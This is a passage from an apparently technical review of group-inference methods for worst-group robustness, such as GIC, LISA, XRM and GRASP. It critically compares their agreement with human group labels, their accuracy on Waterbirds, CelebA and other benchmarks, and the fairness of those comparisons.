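The argument that such errors can be useful depends on the downstream algorithm. Han and Zou obtained their best results with LISA, a method from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*. LISA trains a classifier on mixtures of two examples:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

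where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. It chooses pairs with the same label but different spurious attributes, or with the same attribute but different labels. A same-label pair on Waterbirds could be a landbird in a forest and a landbird on a lake. The mixture is still labelled "landbird", but its background is part forest and part water, so the background says less about the label.

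Han and Zou apply this to a photograph of a blond woman from CelebA. With human labels, LISA can mix her photograph with one of a blond man. If he has long hair, the mixture also shows long hair, which is typical of the blond women who dominate the class. The classifier is then trained on one more example that links long hair with the label "blond".

With GIC's groups, the partner may be a short-haired blond woman whom GIC placed among the men. The mixture then has shorter hair and, in their view, looks more like a blond man. This weakens the link between long hair and the label, even though neither person in the mixture is a man. They argue the same can happen on Waterbirds, where mixing a forest scene with a lake full of trees would add little that looks like water.

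The example works only if hair length is a large part of what the classifier wrongly relies on. Two women may also share make-up, jewellery or facial features that are more common among women than men. Mixing their photographs doesn't weaken the link between those features and blond hair, whereas using a photograph of a long-haired man could. Choosing a partner therefore means trading off hair length against the other differences between the two groups. The benefit also depends on how many of the 1,387 blond men in the training set have long hair. If few do, human labels rarely cause the problem in the example.

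LISA also has less control over hair than the word "mixing" suggests. On CelebA, it uses CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch from another instead of blending the two. A patch that covers only a chin or some background would leave the hair unchanged.

Han and Zou suggest that semantic consistency may explain why GIC with mixing outperformed LISA with human labels. On CelebA, GIC's worst-group accuracy was 89.4% and LISA's was 89.3%, while on Waterbirds GIC did worse, with 86.3% against 89.2%. The 0.1-point gap on CelebA is too small to need an explanation, since LISA's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs.

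GIC's groups reduce accuracy less for mixing than for Group DRO on both datasets, which fits their argument. However, mixing may simply work even when the groups are wrong. Yao and colleagues tested randomly chosen pairs, with and without extra weight for small groups.

| Training method | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.8% | 63.7% |
| Extra weight for small groups, no mixing | 83.3% | 88.0% |
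| Random pairs | 46.4% | 56.2% |
| Random pairs and extra weight | 88.0% | 85.6% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 89.2% |

On CelebA, random pairs with extra weight came within 1.3 points of LISA's chosen pairs, so better or worse pairs could make little difference. The choice of pairs mattered more on Waterbirds, where LISA beat random pairs with extra weight by 3.6 points. If semantic consistency produced better pairs, the benefit would be more likely to show on Waterbirds, but GIC's groups did worse than human labels there.

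### Why the same errors hurt resampling

Han and Zou acknowledge the other side of their argument. If the inferred group of blond men includes some blond women, a method that repeats examples from small groups also repeats these women. Han and Zou say this makes the imbalance worse, because blond women were already common.

Suppose, for illustration, that GIC places 80% of the blond men and 5% of the blond women in its inferred group of blond men. That group would have about 1,110 men and 1,144 women, so just over half of it would be women.

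If a method then gave the two inferred blond groups equal weight, real blond men would receive about 25% of the weight on blond images, compared with 50% with perfect labels and 5.7% with no resampling. Under these assumptions, the errors remove more than half of the intended correction, although the result is still better balanced than the original data.

LISA has this problem too. Yao and colleagues draw a batch from every group at each training step, so small groups already appear more often than they do in the data. When LISA uses GIC's groups, the misplaced women can improve some mixtures but also take up places meant for men. The final accuracy reflects both effects, so we can't separate them from that number alone.

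### Is hair length really the rule?

Han and Zou inferred the patterns by looking at the errors, and they printed a selection of those errors. According to their captions, "most" of the misplaced women have short or hidden hair and "most" of the misplaced men have long hair. Han and Zou do not report how many images they inspected or how common short hair is among the women GIC placed correctly. Short hair could therefore be common among the misplaced women simply because it is common among all the women in the dataset.

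Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, which investigated why a commercial gender classifier made more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on other people. Of the 33 dark-skinned women it misclassified, 29 had short hair. But 72% of the dark-skinned women in the dataset had short hair, so about 24 of the 33 would be expected to have it even if hair length had no effect on errors.

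Muthukumar and colleagues then trained other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. One correctly classified 80.6% of light-skinned women but only 66.3% of dark-skinned women. Because these were different models, the original classifier may still have used hair. But the experiment shows that a gap between the groups can arise without any information about hair.

A blinded rating would provide the missing comparison for GIC. Raters would judge hair length and head coverings in a random sample of correctly and incorrectly placed faces, without knowing which were which. A rater who knew which women were misplaced and expected them to have short hair might count shoulder-length hair as short. The proposed rule would have strong support if 70% of the misplaced women and 20% of the correctly placed ones had short hair, but almost none if the figures were 70% and 65%.

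Measuring hair length would make it possible to separate hair from other features. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) does this with sets of artificial faces designed to differ in hair length, skin tone and gender while staying otherwise alike. Five people rated each face on each attribute, using a five-level scale for hair length, and their ratings usually fell on the same level or on neighbouring ones. The ratings also let the researchers check whether other features had changed by accident.

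Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two gender classifiers, one of them trained on CelebA. Both made more errors on women with shorter hair. Hair length had a negligible effect for men, perhaps because the image generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. These results make Han and Zou's explanation for the misplaced women more plausible, but they do not support the corresponding explanation for men. They also come from classifiers trained to recognise gender, whereas GIC never receives gender labels.

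That difference suggests another explanation for the errors on CelebA. Since GIC learns there mostly from hair-colour labels, it may partly be detecting how much blond hair is visible. Short hair and hats both reduce that amount, so GIC would tend to group a woman who has either with the men, who are associated with non-blond hair, even if nothing else about her looked masculine. Hair colour can't be the whole explanation, because GIC found more than 80% of the minority examples on CelebA and a perfect blond-hair detector would have found none.

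Measuring hair length could help distinguish the two explanations. If GIC responds to hair length, it should misplace short-haired women at similar rates whatever their hair colour. If it responds to visible blond hair, it should misplace non-blond women more often than blond women with hair of the same length. A more direct test would be to edit only the hair length in a photograph and run GIC again.

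Waterbirds would be easier to check. A program could measure the share of green and blue pixels outside the bird, then compare the scenes GIC placed correctly with those it did not. Colour alone would not detect branches or reflections, but it would show whether "greenery" and "large blue areas" are more common among the errors than in the dataset as a whole.

### Can a mismatch be both an error and an advantage?

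Han and Zou present GIC's high precision and recall against the human labels as a success, but also argue that some departures from those labels are improvements. A short-haired blond woman in the inferred group of blond men lowers GIC's precision, but in the mixing example she is a better choice than a long-haired man.

Both claims can be true if most mismatches are harmful but a few help. Precision is then a useful guide only up to a point. A method that corrected GIC's remaining errors on CelebA would score higher on precision and could, by the mixing argument, train a worse classifier. Han and Zou do not say where that point lies or how to recognise a useful mismatch before training. Almost any result can look favourable as long as agreement counts as accuracy and disagreement can count as semantic consistency.

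Their account predicts that robustness depends on which images GIC misplaces, not only on how many. One could test this by randomly changing the human labels until they had the same precision and recall as GIC's groups. With mixing, GIC's groups should then produce a more robust classifier than the altered labels. If the two did equally well, the resemblance between the misplaced images and their new group would have contributed nothing. If GIC's groups beat the altered labels but not the original ones, GIC's errors would be less harmful than random errors but would not be an advantage.

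## Does closer agreement with human labels give a more robust model?

Han and Zou treat helpful mismatches as an exception. They claim that inferred groups generally produce a more robust classifier the more closely they match the human labels. Checking this requires measuring both how well each set of inferred groups agrees with the human labels and the worst-group accuracy of the resulting classifier. Researchers measure agreement in several ways, and the same groups can score well on one measure and badly on another.

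### Four measures of agreement

Suppose human labels place 50 of 1,000 images in a minority group, and an algorithm infers a minority group of 80 images, including 40 of those 50.

| | Inferred minority | Inferred majority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled minority | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Human-labelled majority | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Overall agreement is the share of images that both groupings put in the same group, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The algorithm found 40 of the 50 human-labelled minority images, a recall of 80%. Only 40 of the 80 images in its inferred minority are also in the human-labelled minority, a precision of 50%.

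The 95% doesn't show that the algorithm can find minority images, because an algorithm that put every image in the majority would also score 95%. Recall would expose this failure, since it would be zero if no minority images were found. But neither recall nor precision is enough alone. An algorithm could reach 100% recall by calling all 1,000 images minority, or 100% precision by correctly labeling one image minority and leaving the rest in the majority.

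The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares pairs of images, so nobody has to decide which inferred group corresponds to which human-labelled one. Let $T$ be the number of all pairs, $A$ the number that the human labels put in the same group, $B$ the number that the algorithm puts in the same group, and $S$ the number that both do. If someone shuffled the images at random between groups of the same sizes, $S$ would average $E = AB/T$. The index is

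$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) - E}.$$

In the example, $T$ = 499,500, $A$ = 452,000, $B$ = 425,900 and $S$ = 415,200, so $E$ is about 385,400 and the index is about 0.56. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0. Putting every image in the majority group also scores 0.

Different kinds of error can produce the same index. An inferred group of only 21 images, all of them minority, would also have an index of 0.56, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 42%. The index also falls when an algorithm divides the data more finely than the annotators did. If it found exactly the right 50 minority images but split the other 950 into two halves, the index would drop to 0.16.

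### Where agreement and accuracy rise together

Han and Zou compared GIC's groups with those from an ERM model and from EIIL's inference step. GIC found more of the minority, with recall above 60% on all four datasets and above 80% on three. Its precision was also higher on almost every dataset. They then gave each set of groups to four downstream algorithms. Among these, subsampling discards images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, and upsampling repeats images from the smaller ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with GIC using labelled comparison data.

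| Downstream algorithm | Dataset | ERM groups | EIIL groups | GIC groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Waterbirds | 75.6% | 77.2% | 80.2% |
| Group DRO | CelebA | 77.2% | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| Subsampling | Waterbirds | 79.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
| Subsampling | CelebA | 78.5% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| Upsampling | Waterbirds | 83.8% | 81.3% | 84.1% |
| Upsampling | CelebA | 81.5% | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| Mixing | Waterbirds | 82.1% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
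| Mixing | CelebA | 80.6% | 84.9% | 89.4% |

GIC's groups did best in all eight rows, as the general claim predicts. But with Group DRO on CelebA and upsampling on Waterbirds, GIC's lead over the runner-up is smaller than the runner-up's standard deviation between runs. When GIC used unlabelled comparison data instead, one of the other two methods beat it in three of the eight rows. Each dataset also has only three sets of groups, which differ in more than their agreement with the human labels.

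Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) made a better-controlled comparison in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. They built two versions of SpuCoSun, a dataset of scenes, that differ only in the spurious attribute. In the "fast" version, most recreational scenes contain a golf ball, which a network quickly learns to recognise. In the "slow" version, the object can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, which takes longer to learn. The other three classes of scene have similar objects of their own.

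The inference methods rely on a model learning the spurious attribute early, so in the slow version they wrongly placed a larger share of minority examples in majority groups. If agreement with human labels affects robustness, the worst-group accuracy of these methods should fall, while methods that use human labels should not see a similar drop.

| Method | Source of groups | Fast attribute | Slow attribute |
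|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Inferred | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | Inferred | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | Inferred | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | Human labels | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | Human labels | 64.7% | 65.5% |

JTT and SPARE, which clusters a model's outputs early in training, both lost accuracy as predicted, while the two methods that use human labels did not. EIIL is the exception, although its 1.5-point rise is within its variation between runs.

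Joshi and colleagues also used agreement with human labels to tune group-inference methods. For each combination of settings, they checked how accurately the method sorted human-labelled validation images into majority and minority groups. On three datasets, settings that sorted these images more accurately tended to produce higher worst-group accuracy, though the relationship was weaker for SPARE. The usual way to tune these methods is to train a robust model on the inferred groups for every combination of settings and measure its worst-group accuracy. Skipping the robust training reduces the computation needed for the search by a factor of about 100.

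SpuCoSun's validation set has equal numbers of images from each of 16 groups, only four of which are majority groups, so an algorithm that labelled every image as majority would score 25% rather than the misleading 95% in the worked example. But researchers can use the check only to choose settings for the inference stage, and must decide some other way how often to repeat the minority images afterwards. The check also shows only that agreement is a useful guide when tuning a method, not that the method with the highest agreement will be the most robust.

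### Where they come apart

Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, measured both agreement and worst-group accuracy for several methods. Their own method, GRASP, describes each example by how the model would have to change to fit it better. For a simple classifier that predicts a probability $\hat p_i$ from features $x_i$, this description is the gradient

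$$f_i = (\hat p_i - y_i)\,(x_i, 1),$$

which multiplies the features by the size of the error. Examples that the model classifies correctly and confidently shrink towards zero, while its mistakes keep their full size. GRASP clusters these gradients within each class and discards isolated points as outliers. As a comparison, Zeng and colleagues ran the same clustering on the ordinary features and called this version FeaSP. They trained Group DRO on each set of groups for Waterbirds.

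| Source of groups | Adjusted Rand index | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 0.011 | 69.2% |
| FeaSP | 0.042 | 14.2% |
| GEORGE | 0.283 | 75.2% |
| GRASP | 0.745 | 68.5% |
| Human labels | 1 | 86.7% |

Of the inferred groups, GRASP's have by far the highest index, but its accuracy is only the third highest. EIIL and FeaSP both have an index close to zero, yet their accuracies differ by 55 points. ERM, which uses no groups, scored 60.8%.

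The index itself may explain part of this. It counts pairs, so large groups dominate it. In the Waterbirds training set, landbirds on land supply 91% of the pairs that share a human-labelled group, and waterbirds on land supply 0.02%. An algorithm whose only error was to group all 56 waterbirds on land with the waterbirds on water would still score 0.99, even though it missed the group on which ERM usually does worst.

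The index can also be low for a useful partition. EIIL's ideal split into minority and majority images has an index of only about 0.26 when compared with the four human-labelled groups. Combining that split with the class labels recovers all four groups exactly and raises the index to 1.

In this experiment, Zeng and colleagues used each method's inferred groups to train models with Group DRO, and also used the groups inferred on the validation data to choose Group DRO's settings. A poor result could therefore come from badly chosen settings as well as from bad training groups.

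The other datasets give more support to the idea that closer agreement improves robustness, but the evidence is weak. On a small synthetic dataset, GRASP had the highest index and the highest accuracy (80%), but GEORGE had the second-highest index and the lowest accuracy (53.3%). All the accuracies are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the worst group had only about 15 test examples. On CivilComments, GRASP again had the highest index and accuracy among the methods that infer groups. However, the published table gives GRASP the same average and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments as on a corrupted version of Waterbirds. GEORGE's results also match across the two datasets, so one pair of entries may be a copying error.

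Closer agreement with human groups cannot help when training on those groups doesn't help. COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, has 12 groups based on outcome, race and sex. Group DRO with the human labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 46.3%, slightly below ERM's 47.1%, so a method that matched those labels perfectly would have gained nothing. GRASP's groups had an index of 0.545 and led to 47.4%. Pezeshki and colleagues found something similar on ImageNetBG, a test of whether image classifiers rely on backgrounds. Group DRO scored 78.2% to 78.3% whether it used human groups, XRM's groups or class labels alone.

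A more basic objection, familiar from cluster analysis (the study of dividing data without labels), is that a dataset's labels are usually only one of several valid ways to group it. The photographs in Waterbirds could be divided by background, species, bird size or brightness. An algorithm that sorted them perfectly by species would have found real structure in the data but would still score poorly against the background labels. On this view, a grouping can be judged only by how well it serves a particular use.

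Low agreement with human labels therefore doesn't prove that a grouping has failed, but such a grouping can still produce a poor classifier. FeaSP's groups also disagreed with the labels, and the resulting classifier got only one in seven examples from its worst group right.

Pezeshki and colleagues take the same view of XRM, whose environments matched the visual styles in PACS only weakly or not at all. To see whether these environments were still useful, they used them to train CORAL, an algorithm that makes a network's features have similar statistics in every environment. They used each style in turn as the test set and took the lowest of the four accuracies as the score.

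| Environments used by CORAL | Lowest accuracy across styles |
|---|---|
| Human-labelled styles | 77.7% |
| XRM | 77.3% |
| Random | 71.6% |
| None (ERM) | 72.6% |

XRM's environments did almost as well as the human labels and much better than random ones, so the partition was useful even where it did not follow the styles. But the agreement figures come from the experiment that held out photographs, while the 77.3% comes from the one that held out cartoons. With photographs held out, XRM scored 96.9% and the human labels 96.6%, but ERM already scored 95.6%, so any partition would probably have made little difference there.

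### The same groups with different training methods

If agreement with human labels determined robustness, the difference in performance between using a given set of groups and using the human labels would be roughly the same for every downstream algorithm. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with Group DRO, subsampling and reweighting, which gives examples from small groups more weight in the average loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

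| Dataset | Groups | Group DRO | Reweighting | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Human | 86.5% | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| Waterbirds | XRM | 88.1% | 82.0% | 77.7% |
| CelebA | Human | 88.3% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| CelebA | XRM | 89.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | Human | 73.4% | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| MultiNLI | XRM | 72.1% | 70.2% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments | Human | 73.8% | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| CivilComments | XRM | 72.2% | 72.2% | 44.6% |

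On Waterbirds, Group DRO scored 1.6 points higher with XRM's groups than with the human labels, but subsampling scored 9.4 points lower. XRM's groups agree with the human labels to the same degree whichever algorithm uses them, so no agreement score could have predicted both results.

Pezeshki and colleagues emphasise the average over these four datasets with Group DRO, which is 80.4% for XRM and about 80.5% for human labels. With reweighting, the averages are 76.4% for XRM and 78.7% for human labels, so the claim that XRM matches human labels applies to XRM combined with Group DRO.

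Subsampling may be more sensitive to grouping errors because the size of the smallest group determines how much data remains. With human labels on Waterbirds, it keeps 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 in all. If an inferred group is very small, subsampling discards nearly all the data in the other groups. Reweighting keeps all the data but, like subsampling, fixes each group's influence in advance based on its size. Group DRO adjusts that influence during training as the losses change, so it might recover from groups of the wrong size.

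Subsampling can also be unreliable with human labels. On MultiNLI, its accuracy with those labels had a standard deviation of 25.8 points across ten runs, so some runs must have scored far below others. With XRM's groups, its accuracy was higher and varied far less.

On Waterbirds, GIC's groups led to 83.5% with subsampling and 80.2% with Group DRO, the reverse of the order for XRM. GIC's results therefore do not support the idea that Group DRO generally tolerates errors better. Han and Zou report that with Group DRO, human labels beat GIC's groups by 9.7 points on Waterbirds and 5.1 on CelebA. The gaps are much smaller with mixing, which they tested on four datasets.

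| Dataset | Mixing with human labels (LISA) | Mixing with GIC's groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 73.3% ± 0.2 | 72.2% ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 89.2% ± 0.6 | 86.3% ± 0.1 |
| CelebA | 89.3% ± 1.1 | 89.4% ± 0.2 |
| CivilComments | 72.6% ± 0.1 | 72.5% ± 0.3 |

GIC beats the human labels on only one dataset, and that difference is well within the error bars, as is its loss on CivilComments. The human labels did better on the remaining two datasets. These results are consistent with the view that GIC's errors do little harm when the downstream algorithm mixes images, but they don't show that the errors help.

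### Is recall more important than precision?

Overall scores combine two kinds of error that could have very different effects. A missed minority image gets too little weight in training, and a majority image wrongly placed in the minority group gets too much. Kumar (2026) argues in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that the first error is much more harmful, so recall should matter more than precision.

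Kumar's method looks for minority images after training has finished, when the model classifies nearly all its training images correctly. It assumes that the model classifies majority images by a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", but memorises each exception separately, which should make its predictions on the exceptions more fragile. The method blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. It then retrains the model so that flagged and unflagged images of each class have equal weight. It uses no human group labels and does not require stopping the first model's training early.

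On Waterbirds, the method flagged 462 images, of which 169 were in the minority groups, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. Retraining with the inferred groups still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% with ERM to 80.8%. The same retraining with human labels reached 85.8%, so the inferred groups achieved 82% of the gain from human labels even though most of the flagged images were from majority groups.

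Kumar's figures for the separate groups are less favourable to the argument. Combining the flagging rates with the group sizes gives the precision within each class.

| | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70.7% | 69.6% |
| Precision within the class | 34% | 51% |
| Accuracy with ERM | 77.8% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy with inferred groups | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy with human labels | 89.7% | 85.8% |
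| Share of the possible gain | 27% | 82% |

Recall was almost the same for the two minority groups, but precision was lower for landbirds on water, which received a much smaller share of the possible gain than waterbirds on land. Precision may therefore matter more than the headline result suggests, because examples wrongly included in an inferred minority group would dilute the weight on the true minority. After retraining with equal weights, landbirds on water carry about 18% of the weight on landbirds, and waterbirds on land carry about 26% of the weight on waterbirds. With human labels, both shares would be 50%.

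Retraining also gives waterbirds as much total weight as landbirds, although waterbirds make up only 23% of the data, and this alone could improve accuracy on waterbirds on land. Pezeshki and colleagues' results suggest that the effect is small on this dataset, since reweighting by class alone scored 66.8%, against 66.4% for ERM. But they used a different training set-up, and Kumar reports only one run on one dataset.

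In one experiment, closer agreement with human labels made the model less robust. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from JTT's error set, precision rose from about 46% to about 98% and recall was unchanged, but worst-group accuracy fell by six points, possibly because JTT repeats the error set many times. If the set contains almost only exceptions, landbirds on water can outnumber waterbirds on water in the repeated data, and water then becomes a sign of a landbird. The best precision therefore depends on how strongly the downstream algorithm weights the inferred group.

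### Random errors and systematic ones

Precision and recall don't distinguish between images that an algorithm puts in the wrong group at random and images that it puts there for a shared reason. Random errors are easier to analyse. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when the label for the spurious attribute is wrong with probability $p$, whatever the image looks like.

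They assume two classes of equal size, with a share $\pi$ of the whole dataset in each of the two minority groups. After the flips, each apparent minority group has the share

$$\pi' = (1-p)\,\pi + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi\right).$$

The first term is the minority images that keep their correct label, and the second is the majority images that join them by mistake. Subsampling or reweighting then gives each apparent group a quarter of the total weight. The weight that reaches each true minority group is

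$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi}{4\pi'} + \frac{p\,\pi}{4\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi'\right)},$$

where the second term covers minority images that ended up in a majority group. Suppose the two minority groups together make up 5% of the data, as in Waterbirds, so $\pi = 0.025$.

| Labels flipped | Recall | Precision | Combined weight of the true minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% | 25% |
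| 10% | 90% | 32% | 16% |
| 20% | 80% | 17% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |

Random errors do harm mainly by lowering precision. Flipping 5% of the labels leaves overall agreement at 95% but halves the weight of the minority, because the majority is so large that many of its images get mislabeled as minority. When 50% are flipped, the labels are uninformative and the minority has the same weight as with ERM.

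Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily in the same way, from its value with correct labels to that of ERM. The proof covers a linear classifier with unlimited data and groups of the same symmetric shape. It firmly supports Han and Zou's general claim that closer agreement produces a more robust model in one setting, where errors are random and the minority is small.

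On real datasets, Stromberg and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network, using half of each validation set. On CelebA, accuracy fell clearly as they flipped more labels. With 10% flipped, the methods that relied on these labels did worse than their method, which ignores the labels and treats the examples a deliberately simple model gets wrong as the minority. On MultiNLI, accuracy dropped sharply as the share of flipped labels rose to 10%, then levelled off near the result of ordinary retraining.

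On Waterbirds, even 20% noise made little difference. The validation images used for retraining have balanced backgrounds, so $\pi$ is one quarter and $\pi'$ stays at one quarter for every $p$. The minority groups already had half the weight, so there was no imbalance for the group labels to correct. This result therefore doesn't show that accurate groups are unimportant when the retraining data are unbalanced.

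Inferred groups do not fit the proof's assumption, because the images an algorithm misplaces usually have something in common. This can make the errors less harmful than random ones. In the example with 1,000 images, the 40 majority images in the inferred minority might show scenes such as ponds surrounded by trees. Repeating them would strengthen the link between water and waterbirds less than repeating 40 images of open lakes would.

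Errors in the inferred groups can do more harm when they follow a pattern. Suppose the algorithm finds 40 of 50 minority images. If the ten it missed were a random sample, the 40 would represent them well. If the ten were all waterbirds standing in tall grass, the classifier would get no extra training on such images and might go on misclassifying them. Precision and recall would be the same in both cases.

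Liu and colleagues' replacement experiment comes closest to separating the two kinds of error. Replacing the images in JTT's error set with random ones from the same human-defined groups barely changed worst-group accuracy, so for JTT on Waterbirds it made almost no difference that the original errors were systematic. Han and Zou's mixing argument predicts a larger drop for GIC on CelebA, but they do not report such a swap.

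## How can a method be compared fairly with one that was given human labels?

Methods that infer groups are usually compared with Group DRO trained on human labels, but the score reported for Group DRO varies between papers. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, Han and Zou 89.9%, and Pezeshki and colleagues 86.5%. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (Roburin, Corbière and colleagues, 2022) reports only 83.9%. GramClust, the method proposed in that paper, reached 85.3% with inferred groups, which is higher than the paper's own Group DRO result but lower than the other three.

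The human labels are the same in all four papers, so the 7.5-point spread must come from something else. A comparison isolates the effect of the labels only if both methods use the same downstream algorithm, the same backbone (the pretrained network they build on) and the same tuning budget. It should also state whether human labels were used in training, in validation or only in testing.

### What has to be equal besides the labels

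Inferred groups can wrongly appear better than human labels if the two are tested with different downstream algorithms. In Han and Zou's results on CelebA, GIC with mixing beat Group DRO with human labels by 2.2 points, but GIC's groups did worse than the human labels when each was used with Group DRO.

The backbone matters in the inference stage too. GramClust measures which features of a network tend to be active together in an image, which captures texture and colour more than layout. It then clusters the images by these measurements and passes the clusters to Group DRO. The measurements come from a VGG-19 network, although the final classifier is a ResNet-50. When Roburin and colleagues clustered ordinary ResNet-50 features instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.2%. Simple averages and variances of VGG-19 features gave 85.3%, the same as GramClust, so most of the gain on this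 dataset probably came from changing the network and layer. On CelebA, GramClust's measurements did improve accuracy, reaching 77.9% compared with 69.8% for the averages and variances.

Tuning budgets are harder to equalise. Pezeshki and colleagues tried ten combinations of settings for each downstream algorithm and ten more for XRM's twin networks. Garg and colleagues tried 50 to 100 combinations per dataset for their classification trees, but copied Group DRO's scores from earlier papers. Even equal numbers of trials would not equalise computing time. On the same hardware, training on Waterbirds took 28 minutes for a tree and 567 minutes for JTT.

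Copying scores from other papers can change the apparent size of a gain. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is 57.4% in Liu and colleagues' paper, 58.6% in Han and Zou's, and 67.2% in Pezeshki and colleagues' own runs. JTT's is 69.3% according to Han and Zou and 64.3% according to Pezeshki and colleagues. Both JTT scores are clearly higher than the first two ERM scores, but one is only 2.1 points above the third and the other is 2.9 points below it.

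### Human labels in the validation set

Pezeshki and colleagues' comparison shows how much a method trained without human labels can gain from having them in the validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Human labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% | 76.2% |
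| JTT | No | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 58.9% |
| XRM with Group DRO | No | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% | 80.4% |

XRM's average lead over JTT is 4.2 points if JTT has validation labels and 21.5 points if it doesn't. Both figures are useful, the first when someone has labelled a validation set and the second when nobody has.

Pezeshki and colleagues copied both JTT rows from earlier work, so the runs may differ in more than the labels. Roburin and colleagues ran JTT without early stopping themselves, and their results partly confirm the drop, with accuracy of 56.0% on CelebA but still 82.9% on Waterbirds. The XRM paper also calls JTT the second-best method without human labels, although its table lists another such method, BAM, at 79.8%, only 0.6 points behind XRM.

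ERM gives a cleaner test of validation labels because it never uses groups in training. If its score changes with the validation groups, the change must come from the choice of settings and stopping point. Pezeshki and colleagues chose ERM models by their worst accuracy across classes, across XRM's groups or across human-labelled groups.

| Dataset | ERM, chosen by class | ERM, chosen by XRM's groups | ERM, chosen by human groups | Group DRO, human groups throughout |
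|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 86.5% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 58.6% | 55.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 69.1% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 64.7% | 74.0% | 73.8% |

On CivilComments, ERM with human labels used only for model selection did as well as Group DRO, which also trained on them. A paper that gave validation labels to Group DRO but not to ERM would report a gain of 6.6 points, but ERM could have made the same gain with those labels. On MultiNLI, model selection accounts for 4.1 of the 5.5 points between the first and last columns. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it accounts for almost none of the difference, so nearly all the benefit of the labels came from training.

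GIC also depends on validation labels. Han and Zou's main table lists it among methods that need no group labels, because the column records only whether a method trains on them. But they stop training the final classifier when its worst-group accuracy on human-labelled validation data is highest. They also report results without early stopping, shown here beside those of LISA, which mixes images using human labels.

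| Dataset | GIC with mixing, early stopping | GIC with mixing, no early stopping | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 72.2% | 65.1% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 86.3% | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 89.4% | 86.9% | 89.3% |
| CivilComments | 72.5% | 67.6% | 72.6% |

With early stopping based on human group labels, GIC is within three points of LISA on every dataset. Without early stopping, the gap grows to 9.1 points on Waterbirds and 5.0 on CivilComments. The comparison may overstate the need for human labels, because Han and Zou removed early stopping and did not try stopping by accuracy on the groups GIC inferred. Even so, only the version of GIC that uses human labels nearly matches LISA on every dataset. The version with "unlabelled" comparison data uses them too. GIC infers groups from the validation images without their labels, but Han and Zou then use the group labels of the same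 images to decide when to stop training.

Anyone who has labelled a validation set could also train on it. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this by retraining a network's last layer on a group-balanced part of the validation data. In Han and Zou's table, it scored 92.9% on Waterbirds, 6.6 points above GIC with mixing, but 1.1 to 2.4 points below GIC on the other three datasets. DFR is a fairer comparison for GIC than a method that uses no group labels.

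A method can also use human labels indirectly. Roburin and colleagues point out that EIIL and GEORGE took their Group DRO settings from Sagawa and colleagues, who had found them with human-labelled validation data. Similarly, GramClust's main results use the network layer whose clusters agreed best with the human labels on the Waterbirds validation set. A complete declaration of label use would include inherited settings and checks of this kind as well as direct uses.

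| Method | Groups in training | Groups for choosing or stopping models | Groups in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, as an oracle | Human | Human | Human |
| JTT | Inferred | Human | Human |
| GIC with mixing | Inferred | Human | Human |
| GramClust, inherited settings | Inferred | Human, at second hand | Human |
| GramClust, own validation groups | Inferred | Inferred | Human |
| XRM with Group DRO | Inferred | Inferred | Human |
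| Classification trees | Inferred | Inferred | Human |

### Choosing a model by its accuracy on inferred groups

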